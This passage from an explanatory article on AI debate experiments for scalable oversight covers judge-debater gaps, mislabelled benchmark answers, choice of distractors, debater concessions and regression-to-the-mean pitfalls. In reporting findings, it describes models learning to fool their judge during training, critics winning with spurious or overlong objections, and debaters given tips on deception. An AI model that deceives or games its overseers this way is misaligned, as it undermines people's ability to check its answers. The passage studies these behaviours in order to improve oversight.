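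| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

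The last two gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out gains much above 3 to 5 points.

The debater solves more problems than the judge in every row, but the size of the gap doesn't predict where debate will help. On the programming problems, the largest gap in solving ability is 13 points, between Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, and debate had no effect there. Debate helped a lot with the two larger Qwen models, where the gap is under 9 points.

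The critic's advantage over the unaided judge in telling right solutions from wrong ones did predict the gains. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was only 0.7 points ahead of Qwen3-4B and slightly behind gpt-oss-20B. This makes sense because the judge has to assess a solution that already exists, and a model may be able to spot a bug in a program that it couldn't have written. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them. Solo solve rates are therefore the wrong measure for choosing questions, at least when the judge is assessing a finished solution.

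The judge also has to make good use of the critic. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who reached correct verdicts had usually worked through the problem themselves, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. It had started summarising the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

Where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. The gain seems close to what a judge would get by simply adopting the opinion of a better-informed critic, which is roughly the difference between their scores. The critics were free to say what they believed, so the experiment shows that a weaker judge can benefit from an independent critic who isn't trying to mislead it. It doesn't test whether the judge could resist a critic of the same ability who had to defend a falsehood,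 as the dishonest debater must in most of the QuALITY experiments.

Elasky and colleagues also found that a stronger judge greatly reduced debate's advantage over consultancy. They gave the finished transcripts from the first pair in the table to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The score with debate barely changed, from 83.3% to 83.7%, but the score with consultancy rose from 69.2% to 80.5%. Debate's advantage fell from 14 points to about 3, only because the stronger judge needed less help.

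Part of the original 14-point advantage came from instructing the judge to be sceptical of the proposer's defence and to build its own check. These instructions led the smaller judge to reject good solutions when it heard only one side. With simpler instructions, the advantage was 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the more reliable estimate. With the simpler instructions and the stronger judge, it was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

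### Checkable answers can still be wrong

A computer marks the answers to programming and maths problems, but somebody has to write the tests, so the labels can still be doubtful, as they are in reading comprehension. Elasky and colleagues had earlier run debates on BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks. After a debate, judges approved 90% of the solutions that were marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution.

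The researchers had models review the tasks, with people checking some of the harder cases, and the reviewers found a problem in 57% of the tasks. One task asks for a series of dates with both endpoints included. The range from 1 to 10 January contains ten dates, but the test accepts only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge agreed with them, and the test marked all three wrong. Debaters who explain the specification well will make this worse, because they persuade the judge of a correct answer that the test marks wrong. The researchers corrected the set but kept it out of their main experiments.

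They also abandoned maths problems marked by the final number alone, because bad reasoning can still produce the right number. In one trial debate, the proposer assumed without proof that a certain sequence gave the maximum. The critic didn't challenge this assumption and only checked the arithmetic, and the final number was correct. A judge who approves such a solution gets credit even though nobody in the debate has established that it is right.

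### Choosing problems for debate training

Researchers who train debaters have used maths problems of this kind anyway, because training needs many questions and final answers are easy to mark. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge decides only whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the working. The objection about bad reasoning still applies, but researchers can use the answers to measure clearly whether training has made the model better at the problems or just better at persuading the judge.

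Debaters also improve during training, so problems that are suitable at the start may not stay suitable. The researchers chose a private set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for secondary-school students. They wanted problems that the model couldn't yet reliably solve, and solutions that it couldn't yet reliably criticise.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 66% of the problems alone. The model in training began slightly below that and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, a rough ceiling. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the solution-only peak and this ceiling, but that gap was less than 5 points. The researchers put more weight on what happened after the peak, when the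 model trained without a critic learned to fool the judge and got worse at maths, while the accuracy of the one trained with debate held steady.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier problems and got a less encouraging result. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they used MATH, an older set of competition problems, most of which their model could solve before training. The judge could already tell most right solutions from wrong ones. They limited the model to 768 tokens of reasoning, apparently to make it fail more often. The model's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

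Capping a model's reasoning does create headroom, but the model then makes mistakes because it runs out of space, and a judge may spot these more easily than mistakes on a problem that is too hard. If the judge could already recognise most correct solutions, the critic also had few honest ways to win, which might explain the spurious objections. This can't be the full explanation, because on the harder problems the critic also came to dominate in early trials by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words.

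### How far the window has moved

In three years, GPQA has gone from too hard for debate experiments to too easy. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, too low for it to argue well, while leading models now score above 90% on GPQA Diamond. The two scores come from different subsets of the questions, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. If a model that accurate judged a debate between copies of itself on the Diamond questions, debate could raise its accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and by even less if any of the official answers are wrong.

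Easier question sets had the same problem earlier. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes tests that used 100 grade-school maths questions from GSM8K, with wrong answers generated for them. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the debaters were stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some of which had a calculator. Models of GPT-4o-mini's generation could already solve most such questions alone.

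An experimenter can restore the gap by choosing a weaker judge, as Elasky and colleagues did by pairing each debater with a smaller or older model. But it's important to measure the gap on the actual questions, because a model that is better overall may have little to add on a particular set. Carro and colleagues relied on general leaderboards to show that Claude Opus 4.5 was more capable than its model judges, but two of those judges already knew about 85% of the answers before the debate.

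With human judges, the gap between judges and debaters on GPQA is probably wider than ever. In 2023, non-experts with full web access scored 34% on the four-option questions. They would do better with two options, but there is no reason to think that people have learned much graduate chemistry since then, while models have gone from knowing too little to knowing almost everything on the test. The gain that Carro and colleagues found among human judges, on questions that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 could mostly answer already, supports this. The experimenter would have to keep the judges away from AI assistants, as Rein and colleagues did, because someone who can ask a current model no longer counts as a non-expert.

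## Which wrong answer should the dishonest debater defend?

Most of these question sets offer four options per question, but a debate needs only two answers. One is the official answer, and the experimenter either picks the other from the three wrong options or writes a new wrong answer. This choice affects how often the judge is right before the debate starts and how good a case the dishonest debater can make.

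### Where the wrong answer comes from

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both used QuALITY's best distractor, the wrong answer chosen by the untimed validators. That label can rest on very few votes, since 59% of the questions that Michael et al. used had only three of these validators. As an illustration, if three validators each chose among the three wrong options at random, they would choose three different options 22% of the time, and there would be no winner.

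Parrish and colleagues also accepted wrong options that had fooled most of the timed validators. Those validators had only skimmed the story, so this test shows which options tempt people who know little about it.

Kenton and colleagues used the best distractor for QuALITY but random wrong options for their other multiple-choice sets. Their QuALITY experiments therefore differ from their MMLU experiments in two ways: the judge can't see the story, and the wrong answer is one that readers found tempting. Their two versions of GPQA make a fairer comparison because both use random wrong options.

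Some question sets, such as the maths set GSM8K, include correct solutions but no wrong ones. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a wrong solution to each of 100 problems. The model first listed mistakes an AI might make, then drafted at least three wrong solutions, criticised them and submitted the most plausible. The researchers asked for conceptual mistakes, such as confusing "4 more than last time" with "last time was 4 more", because debaters with calculators would easily catch bad arithmetic.

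Another method is to show the judge the question with all four options, record the probability it assigns to each, and give the dishonest debater the wrong option with the highest probability. None of the experiments described so far did this. The method would leave the judge more headroom than any other choice from the same options, provided that the experimenter averages the probabilities over several runs, since a single run is noisy. But two judges would often get different wrong answers to the same question, which would make it hard to compare the judges.

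| Source of the wrong answer | Where researchers used it |
| --- | --- |
| Option that careful readers most often called the best distractor | Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues, for QuALITY |
| Option that fooled most hurried readers, or that most careful readers called the best distractor | Parrish and colleagues |
| Random wrong option | Kenton and colleagues, for GPQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA and MMMU |
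| Wrong answer that a model wrote to be tempting | Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, for GSM8K |
| Statement that the researchers wrote | Carro and colleagues |
| Mistake that a model made while trying to solve the problem | Kenton and colleagues, for GSM8K; Elasky and colleagues |
| Option that the judge finds most tempting | None of these experiments |

### How the choice changes the headroom

Suppose a judge sees a question with four options and gives the correct answer a credence (a subjective probability) of 0.40 and the three distractors 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. If the experimenter keeps only the most tempting distractor, and the judge chooses between the two remaining answers in proportion to its credences, it picks the correct answer with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35), or about 53%.

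| Distractor left in | Judge's credence in it | Naive accuracy | Headroom if the labels are perfect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most tempting | 0.35 | 53% | 47 points |
| Second | 0.15 | 73% | 27 points |
| Least tempting | 0.10 | 80% | 20 points |
| Random, on average | | 69% | 31 points |

If judges reached 90% accuracy after a debate in both cases, debate would beat the naive baseline by 37 points with the most tempting distractor and by 21 points with a random one. In practice, accuracy after debate would probably differ too, because a random wrong answer is usually harder to defend.

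The example assumes that the judge picks in proportion to its credences. A judge that always picked the likelier answer would get this question right against any of the three distractors, leaving no headroom. Khan and colleagues' model judges were closer to this because they ran at temperature zero, which makes a model give its most probable response. The choice of distractor matters for such a judge only on questions where the judge finds at least one wrong option more likely than the correct answer.

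The choice of wrong answer also affects real judges' accuracy. In the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the accuracy of judges who had only the story varied by up to 8 points depending on how the wrong answer was selected. That is nearly as large as debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy with Khan and colleagues' human judges.

### Tempting to whom?

The best distractor may not be the option that most tempts the judge, because the validators who chose it had read the whole story and a debate judge hasn't. In the example above, the validators might choose the option to which the judge assigns a probability of only 0.10, perhaps because it sounds odd to someone who doesn't know the plot. Naive accuracy would then be 80%, higher than with a random distractor.

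Two properties of a wrong answer matter here. Its plausibility to someone who knows only the question determines the naive baseline. How well someone can defend it from the text determines how much the dishonest debater can do during the debate. These can come apart, as they do in two invented answers to the question of why the lighthouse keeper lets the supply boat leave without him:

- He is too ill to travel. Nothing in the question rules this out, so judges might split evenly before the debate. But the story has him hauling in nets that same morning, and the honest debater can end the argument with one quotation.
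- He thinks the boat is a ghost. Most judges would reject this at once, yet the keeper mutters something of the kind twice in the story. The dishonest debater has real evidence, and a debate could make the judges less accurate.

Debate would look very good with the first answer and useless or harmful with the second, even with equally skilled debaters. An experimenter who wants a demanding test needs a wrong answer that is plausible beforehand and defensible afterwards.

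QuALITY's best distractors seem reasonably plausible at first glance. Michael and colleagues' judges began 97% of their debates with between 35% and 65% confidence in each answer, so very few of the wrong answers looked absurd to them. It is harder to measure how defensible the answers were, but one sign of a weak answer is that the debater defending it gives up.

### When the dishonest debater gives up

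Khan and colleagues found that language models conceded much more often when defending the wrong answer than the right one, sometimes even when the prompt told them not to. They attribute this to RLHF, which rewards models for being honest. On datasets such as MMLU, debaters that couldn't find a convincing argument sometimes pointed out the errors in their own solutions.

If the judge reaches the right answer because a debater conceded, the result shows only that the debater was honest. Debate is meant for cases where the debater may be dishonest or may not know the answer either. If a model is willing to say which answer is wrong, the experimenter can ask it directly instead of running a debate.

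Concessions raise accuracy under consultancy as well, so they don't always favour debate. In the lighthouse example from the start, judges were right 82% of the time with debate, 72% with consultancy and 55% with no help. If, again as an illustration, a fifth of the dishonest debaters and dishonest consultants conceded and judges always believed them, accuracy would rise to about 86% with debate and 77% with consultancy. Debate's advantage over the naive baseline would grow from 27 points to 31, but its advantage over consultancy would shrink from 10 points to 9. Dishonest consultants fooled more judges without concessions, so their concessions correct more mistakes.

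Small changes to the prompt can affect how often models concede. When Khan and colleagues reworded part of the consultant's prompt, it conceded on an additional 3% of all questions. That could raise judge accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, and by less in practice, because judges would have got some of those questions right anyway. But the researchers compared many prompts, and the effects of several such changes could add up.

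Debaters conceded more often when a second model criticised each argument before they revised it. The critic sometimes made demands that nobody defending a false answer could meet. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by repeating the assigned answer in the prompt, telling the debater that it could ignore some of the criticism, and asking the critic to help the debater argue its side. With Claude 2.1, inserting a message in which the model appeared to confirm the answer it was defending also helped.

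The researchers also tried giving the dishonest debater its own prompt, with tips on how to deceive. Judge accuracy went up, but usually because the debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer. They went back to giving both debaters the same instructions, and they advise against using judge accuracy to choose between prompts. Instead, they used Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess, calculated from debates in which each debater argued both sides. A debater that concedes loses more debates and gets a lower rating, even as the judge's accuracy improves.

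Assigning the best distractor also helped keep the dishonest debater from conceding. QuALITY's stories are long, so they often contain many quotations that make the best distractor look true, and a model that has something to quote is less likely to concede. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate experiments partly for this reason. On MMLU and similar datasets, they couldn't stop the concessions by changing the prompt, and they suggested using models trained to be helpful but not honest.

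Those were 2023 models, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues still guarded against the problem when they used late-2024 models. Their prompt warned the debater that the whole experiment would be invalid unless it argued as well as it could.

### Bad liars

A model's arguments can also reveal that it is defending the wrong answer, even if it never concedes. That may be why judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). With dishonest human consultants, judges were right only 60% of the time.

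Michael and colleagues suggest a judge who catches the consultant in a clumsy lie, or gets it to produce good arguments for the other side, can be fairly sure its answer is wrong. An honest consultant gives the judge no similarly clear sign that its answer is right, so the judge may never stop doubting it. The gap between 87% and 74% could still be due to chance, because there were only 76 consultancies with GPT-4 in total. The difference between GPT-4 and the dishonest humans is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

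It also helps explain why consultancy with GPT-4 did as well as debate in that study, since the comparison depends on a consultant who lies persuasively.

The human debaters had a strong reason to keep arguing even when they were losing, because their score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer. A debater scored −1 if the judge was undecided, but −4.3 if the judge gave their answer only a 5% chance. Even so, Michael and colleagues warn that some dishonest debaters may have given up too easily or missed better strategies, which would make debate look more effective than it is.

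### When the wrong answer is nearly right

The distractors that best keep a debater from conceding may also be the most defensible. Khan and colleagues say that models usually agree to argue for the best distractor because the story can be ambiguous enough to support it. That ambiguity also casts doubt on the official answer.

If the lighthouse keeper is both waiting for his brother and avoiding the inspector, neither debater has to lie. They end up arguing about whether "why" in the question means his main reason or any reason, and the judge can't settle that by learning more about the story.

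Michael and colleagues told their participants how people had written and checked the QuALITY questions, and asked judges to pick the answer marked as correct, even if that meant guessing what the question's writer had in mind. Someone who asks an AI system their own question already knows what they meant. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters might need to ask the judge what they meant before committing to an answer.

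Few of the judges' mistakes in their debates came from outright quibbles. They blamed slight differences in meaning for 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, or about two debates. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a judge's false intuition, which is easier to do when the wrong answer is tempting. These cases are a fair test of debate because the honest debater could in principle have corrected the intuition with evidence from the story.

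Instructions to the debaters can add to the ambiguity. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues told their debaters to look for "a plausible interpretation of the question that would make your answer right". This is a sensible way to prevent concessions, but it encourages the dishonest debater to argue about what a maths problem means even when the mathematics is clear.

Distractors that are arguably correct usually reduce the measured benefit of debate. If both answers are equally good, judges will agree with the official one about half the time, with or without a debate. For example, if 20 of 100 questions are like this and debate raises accuracy from 50% to 90% on the other 80, the measured gain is 32 points instead of 40. An experimenter can look for such questions by giving new readers the full text and both answers, without saying which is official, and letting them reply that both are defensible.

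### Options that refer to other options

Some options stop making sense when the experimenter removes others. If the correct answer is "all of the above" and the experimenter keeps only one other option, that option is also true. The dishonest debater then defends a true statement, while the honest debater also has to defend two statements that the judge can't see. If "all of the above" is the wrong answer, the dishonest debater has to defend options that the judge can't see.

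"None of the above" causes a different problem. When it is correct, the honest debater only has to show that the other option is false, without knowing the real answer. Khan and colleagues removed both kinds of option. Options such as "both A and C" cause similar problems, but a search for the word "above" would miss them.

### Clues in the answers themselves

The options alone may let a judge guess the correct answer without knowing the subject or reading the debate. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Artifacts or Abduction* by giving four language models the options from three multiple-choice datasets without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer, by as much as 33 percentage points.

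Memorisation alone didn't seem to explain this. The models appeared to compare the options, and could sometimes work out the question. In a 2025 follow-up, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur and colleagues found that models that reason before answering can also succeed without seeing the question, partly by reconstructing it.

These results are for full sets of options, and cutting a set to two options changes which clues are available. For example, a writer might alter the correct date, 3 May 1920, to make the wrong options 3 June 1920, 3 May 1921 and 8 May 1920. A model could guess the correct date because it is the only one that differs from each of the others in just one part. If only 3 May 1920 and 8 May 1920 remain, the model can't use this pattern to choose between them.

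Other clues to the answer are more powerful with two options than with four. Ruling out one absurd option in four raises a guesser's chance from 25% to 33%, but ruling out one in two reveals the answer. This is another reason not to choose the wrong answer at random, since a random choice will sometimes be the one option that nobody would believe. Differences in length or style also remain. If the correct answer is a careful sentence with two qualifications and the wrong one is a blunt generalisation, a judge may be able to pick the correct one without reading the question.

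The risk that a judge will learn to tell right answers from wrong ones by their style is greatest when the two have different authors. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues paired GSM8K's own solutions with wrong ones by Claude. They prompted Claude to copy the format of the correct solution, remove extra remarks in brackets, and show the mistaken step, because a gap in the working would look suspicious. They also ruled out impossible results, such as a negative height.

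Even so, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did well before hearing any arguments. The published scores imply that it gave the correct solution an average probability of about 81% at that point, and about 85% after a debate in which both sides spoke at once. The judge may have solved the problems itself or noticed something about the wrong solutions, but we can't tell which from these scores.

Kenton and colleagues used the same problems, but Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both programs in each pair, so the programs didn't differ in authorship. However, the negated statements in their logic puzzles are an obvious clue, because a judge can reject the wrong answer by comparing its statements with the facts in the question, without following the argument.

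Showing the judge the two answers without the question is an easy test for clues like these. Accuracy well above 50% means that something in the answers reveals which one is correct. Experimenters should run the test on the final pairs. A test on all four options can pick up patterns that disappear when the options are cut to two, and it can understate the effect of a weak distractor, which matters more when it is the only wrong answer. Khan and colleagues' pairs would probably pass, at least with GPT-4-Turbo, which scored 48% on them even when it could see the question.

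### Letting the debaters propose the answers

All these problems arise because someone has to supply a wrong answer. If the debaters choose their own answers, as in the original 2018 proposal, no model has to defend something it believes to be false, so there are fewer forced concessions. The method also works when nobody knows the answer. Elasky and colleagues' experiments come close to this method. Kenton and colleagues' open debate only lets the model choose a side, and both answers still come from the dataset.

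Judges may find a model's own mistakes harder to catch than wrong answers it was assigned to defend. Kenton and colleagues compared consultants who chose their answer with consultants who were assigned one. Judges did about equally well in both cases when the consultant was right, but when it was wrong, they did worse if it had chosen the answer itself. The researchers suspect that the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average, whereas assigned wrong answers are spread over easy and hard questions. Experiments with assigned answers may therefore overstate how well judges would catch a model's real mistakes.

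However, free choice makes results harder to compare, and a good model makes few mistakes to study. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, so it would get only about 15 wrong in a sample of 128. A stronger debater would make fewer errors, and on different questions, so the experimenter couldn't tell whether a change in the judge's accuracy came from the arguments or from the questions.

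Overall accuracy also becomes misleading when models choose which answer to defend. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a protocol in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose sides on a sample of GSM8K problems, it argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything would be right just as often, without providing any oversight. Researchers who let models choose therefore have to report judges' accuracy separately for when the model is right and when it is wrong.

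Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer to keep assigning answers. They run each protocol twice, with the model arguing once for the true answer and once for the false one, and compare how much the judge believes it each time. If the judge gives the model's answer a probability of 80% when it is true and 60% when it is false, the model does better by telling the truth, and the 20-point difference shows how strong that incentive is. This allows a fair comparison between protocols, but the experimenter again needs a wrong answer for every question.

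A compromise is to collect a model's own mistakes once and assign the same ones in every experiment, as Kenton and colleagues did with their maths programs. The errors are then natural and the same for every protocol. But the collection will go out of date, because mistakes that Gemini 1.0 Pro made in 2024 may be obvious to a newer judge.

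## What goes wrong when questions are kept because someone failed them?

An experimenter who needs more headroom can test the judge on every question and keep only the ones it gets wrong. The judge then starts from a score of 0%, which understates its ability, because it missed some questions through bad luck and others by giving the right answer when the label was wrong. If the experimenter uses 0% as the baseline, the unlucky misses make debate look much better than it is, since the judge would get some of those questions right on a second try without debate. The wrong labels make debate look worse, because a judge that gets better at finding the truth is more likely to be marked wrong on those questions.

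### Regression to the mean

A judge that knows nothing about 100 two-option questions will get about 50 right by guessing. If the experimenter keeps only the questions it got wrong and has it guess again, it will get about half of those right. Its score on those questions rises from 0% to about 50%, although it has learned nothing. If the judge had read a debate before the second round, the debate would appear to have added about 50 points, even if the judge couldn't understand it.

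This is regression to the mean. A score depends partly on how hard the question is and partly on the judge's luck. Questions with the worst scores tend to be hard ones on which the judge was also unlucky. The next time, they are just as hard, but the judge's luck is usually better.

Most judges know some of the answers, so the effect is usually smaller. Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in half of the 100 questions, and a 30% chance in the other half. It fails about 5 questions in the easy half and 35 in the hard half, so the experimenter keeps 40. In a new run without any help, the judge will on average get 4.5 of the 5 and 10.5 of the 35 right, which is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%.

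In general, the expected score in the new run is:

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

Here E means the average over all questions before filtering. The denominator is the share of questions the judge fails in the first run. The numerator is the share it fails in the first run and answers correctly in the second.

How far the score rebounds depends on how stable the judge's errors are. Beta distributions, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, make this easy to calculate. Beta(6,4) and Beta(0.6,0.4) both have an average p of 60%. Under Beta(6,4), most questions have a p between 40% and 80%, so luck plays a large part in almost every answer. Under Beta(0.6,0.4), most have a p near 0% or 100%, so the judge makes largely the same mistakes every time. For Beta(a,b), the formula simplifies to a/(a + b + 1), or to a/(a + b + k) if the experimenter keeps only questions that the judge fails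 k times in a row.

| Failures needed to keep a question (illustrative) | Judge's score in the selection runs | Unstable errors, Beta(6,4): share kept | Unstable errors: score in a new run | Stable errors, Beta(0.6,0.4): share kept | Stable errors: score in a new run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| One | 0% | 40% | 55% | 40% | 30% |
| Two | 0% | 18% | 50% | 28% | 20% |
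| Three | 0% | 9% | 46% | 22% | 15% |

With unstable errors, the experimenter discards 60% of the questions after one run, and the rest are only 5 points harder than the full set. With stable errors, the filter works much better, and the judge's accuracy on the remaining questions is half its accuracy on the full set. But the judge scored 0% on those questions in the run used to select them, and an experimenter who compares debate with that score still credits debate with 30 points that the judge would have gained without it.

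When there are only two options, a judge that doesn't know the answer should be right half the time, so one that scores 15% is leaning towards the wrong answer. An experimenter who keeps only questions that were failed repeatedly therefore ends up testing whether debate can correct a judge's false beliefs. That's worth testing, but it's different from testing whether debate can inform a judge that has no opinion.

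*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a large set of expert-level questions, shows what happens when errors are mostly stable. It rejected any question that language models answered correctly. On the questions that remained, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, names all three among the models the questions were put to. Any model that had to fail a question before it could enter the set had effectively scored 0%, so even these low scores would be a small rebound. The rebound is small partly because lucky guesses are rare on questions like these. A model that can't read ancient Palmyrene script is unlikely to guess the translation of a tombstone, whereas a debate judge who knows nothing still guesses right half the time.

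### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the luck

At temperature zero, a language model should give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, so p is either 0% or 100% for each question as long as the prompt stays exactly the same. But if the judge would have answered correctly with the options in the other order, or with a slightly different instruction, its failure was partly bad luck in how the prompt was written. The experimenter can't hold the prompt fixed, because a judge in a debate has to read a transcript that wasn't in the baseline prompt.

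Khan and colleagues found that model judges' accuracy could change dramatically when they swapped the answers' A and B labels but kept the arguments the same. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo were the most sensitive to this. High confidence doesn't guarantee a stable answer, since GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident even when the swap had reversed its decision.

The most extreme case was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training as an assistant, which always predicted A. Suppose an experimenter used a judge like this and made A the correct answer in half of the questions. The judge would score 50%, and a failure filter would keep the questions where the correct answer was B. It would fail all of these again each time the experimenter repeated the run. If the experimenter then swapped the options for the debate, the judge would get them all right. Debate would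 seem to have raised its accuracy from 0% to 100%, even though the arguments had no effect on its answers.

Khan and colleagues avoided this by having the model judge each debate in both orders and averaging the results. In the example, that would give 50%, the correct score for a judge that ignores the content. People also favoured answers in certain positions, and did so more strongly when they had no transcript to read, presumably because they had little else to base a guess on.

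Other results from the same study suggest that many of the judges' errors are unstable. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each debate several times at a higher temperature, which makes its responses vary, the majority verdict was 4 points more accurate than a single judgement. The effect was larger for human judges, who were individually right after 88% of debates. Combining up to six judges' answers, weighted by their confidence, raised this to between 95% and 98%. If the questions that judges got wrong had been too hard for everyone, combining answers would have made no difference. If an experimenter had kept only the questions that one of these judges got wrong, another judge could probably have answered most of them.

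### When other people's failures decide

None of this biases the judge's baseline if questions were kept because someone else failed them. The hurried readers whose mistakes define QuALITY's HARD subset weren't the judges in the later debates, so their bad luck on a question doesn't affect the judge's luck.

The readers' own scores do regress to the mean. Suppose each hurried reader has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. The questions are then all equally difficult, but half will end up in the HARD subset because at most two of the five readers happened to get them right. The readers' recorded score on these questions would be 31%, while five new readers would score 50%.

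HARD questions make up about half of QuALITY, but luck can't be the whole explanation, since the models that Pang and colleagues tested also did worse on them. The label does pick out harder questions, but with only five votes per question, it must also include many that are no harder than average. The experimenter therefore has less headroom than you would expect from the name. The easier questions don't inflate debate's advantage, because the judge's measured score already reflects them.

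Filtering on a different model's failures works in much the same way. Two models from the same company may consistently make many of the same errors, so questions that one fails are likely to be hard for the other too. This lowers the second model's true baseline, as the experimenter intended. The baseline score is biased only if it comes from the same run that selected the questions.

### Keeping questions that experts got right

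Selection can also make experts look better than they are. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both kept only questions for which every untimed reader had chosen the official answer. Those readers therefore have a perfect score on those questions, but new readers would not.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a careful reader's chance of choosing the official answer varies across questions as Beta(9,1), which averages 90%. A new reader would then be right 92% of the time on questions that three readers all got right, and 93% on questions that five all got right. An experimenter who used the original readers' 100% as the expert topline would overstate it by nearly 8 points with three readers and nearly 7 with five. Most of the questions Michael and colleagues used had only three original readers.

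Pang and colleagues' figures include a real example. The original annotators' majority answer is right by definition, because their votes decided the official answers. When new readers later answered a sample of the questions, their majority answer was right only 93.5% of the time.

The debate researchers didn't use 100% as their topline. Khan and colleagues measured the topline for models in a separate run, and for people they treated Pang and colleagues' 89% on HARD questions as a lower bound. Michael and colleagues estimated a topline of 92.5% but note that the true figure may be higher, since debaters can sometimes guess the intended answer even when they disagree with it.

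GPQA Diamond seems to offer another test, because two groups of experts have tried it. LabIndex, a website that tracks AI benchmarks, reports that the original validating specialists scored 81.3% on Diamond and 65% overall. They would have scored 100% on Diamond if it included only questions where both specialists picked the official answer, so it presumably also includes questions that a specialist got wrong but accepted after reading the explanation.

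OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and that its o1 model beat them. A press report excerpted by Human Progress, a news and data website, puts the new experts' score at just under 70%. That is 11 points below the original specialists' score on Diamond and about 5 points above their overall average. Regression to the mean would produce a score in this range, because questions were chosen for Diamond partly on the basis that the original specialists had answered them correctly.

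But the two groups may not have worked under the same conditions. According to Samuel Bowman's slides for *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the original validators checked questions from their own subfield. OpenAI's announcement describes the newcomers only as experts with PhDs. It doesn't mention how closely the questions matched their specialities, how long they had, what they earned for correct answers, or whether they could search the web. A chemist answering questions about an unfamiliar branch of chemistry will do worse even without a selection effect. The 11-point drop is therefore consistent with regression to the mean, but we can't tell how much of the drop regression explains.

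The choice of figure matters because o1's score of 77.3%, with one attempt per question, is above that of the experts OpenAI recruited but below the validators' recorded score. The recruited experts' score is the better topline in one respect, since their answers did not affect which questions were in the set.

The non-experts' recorded scores on Diamond are too low for the same reason. A question was kept only if at most one of its three non-experts got it right, so their score on the set can't exceed 33%. If they had all guessed among the four options, their recorded score on the selected questions would average 17%, while new guessers would average 25%. The published non-expert score is therefore a poor baseline for debates on Diamond with human judges, even after adjusting for the number of options.

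### Failures collect wrong labels

When the official answer to a two-option question is wrong, the judge is marked wrong for choosing the correct one. The better the judge, the more often this happens. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and the judge picks the truly correct answer with probability q, then the share of its recorded failures that come from wrong labels is:

eq / [eq + (1 − e)(1 − q)]

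Suppose 3% of labels are wrong and the judge picks the truth equally often whether or not the label is right. The table shows what an experimenter would get by keeping only the questions the judge failed.

| How often the judge picks the truth (illustrative) | Wrong labels among all questions | Wrong labels among recorded failures | Highest score a perfectly informed judge could get on the failures |
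| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| 70% | 3% | 7% | 93% |
| 90% | 3% | 22% | 78% |
| 99% | 3% | 75% | 25% |

In the bottom row, if debate always led the judge to the truth, the judge would score 25%, half what it would get by guessing. An experimenter who trusted the labels would conclude that debate misleads judges.

The two problems can occur together and partly hide each other. Suppose the judge that picks the truth 90% of the time has the same chance on every question. The experimenter keeps only the questions it failed, so its recorded score on them is 0%. After a perfect debate it scores 78%, and debate appears to have added 78 points. But the judge would have scored about 73% on these questions in a second run without debate, so the real gain on the official labels is between 5 and 6 points.

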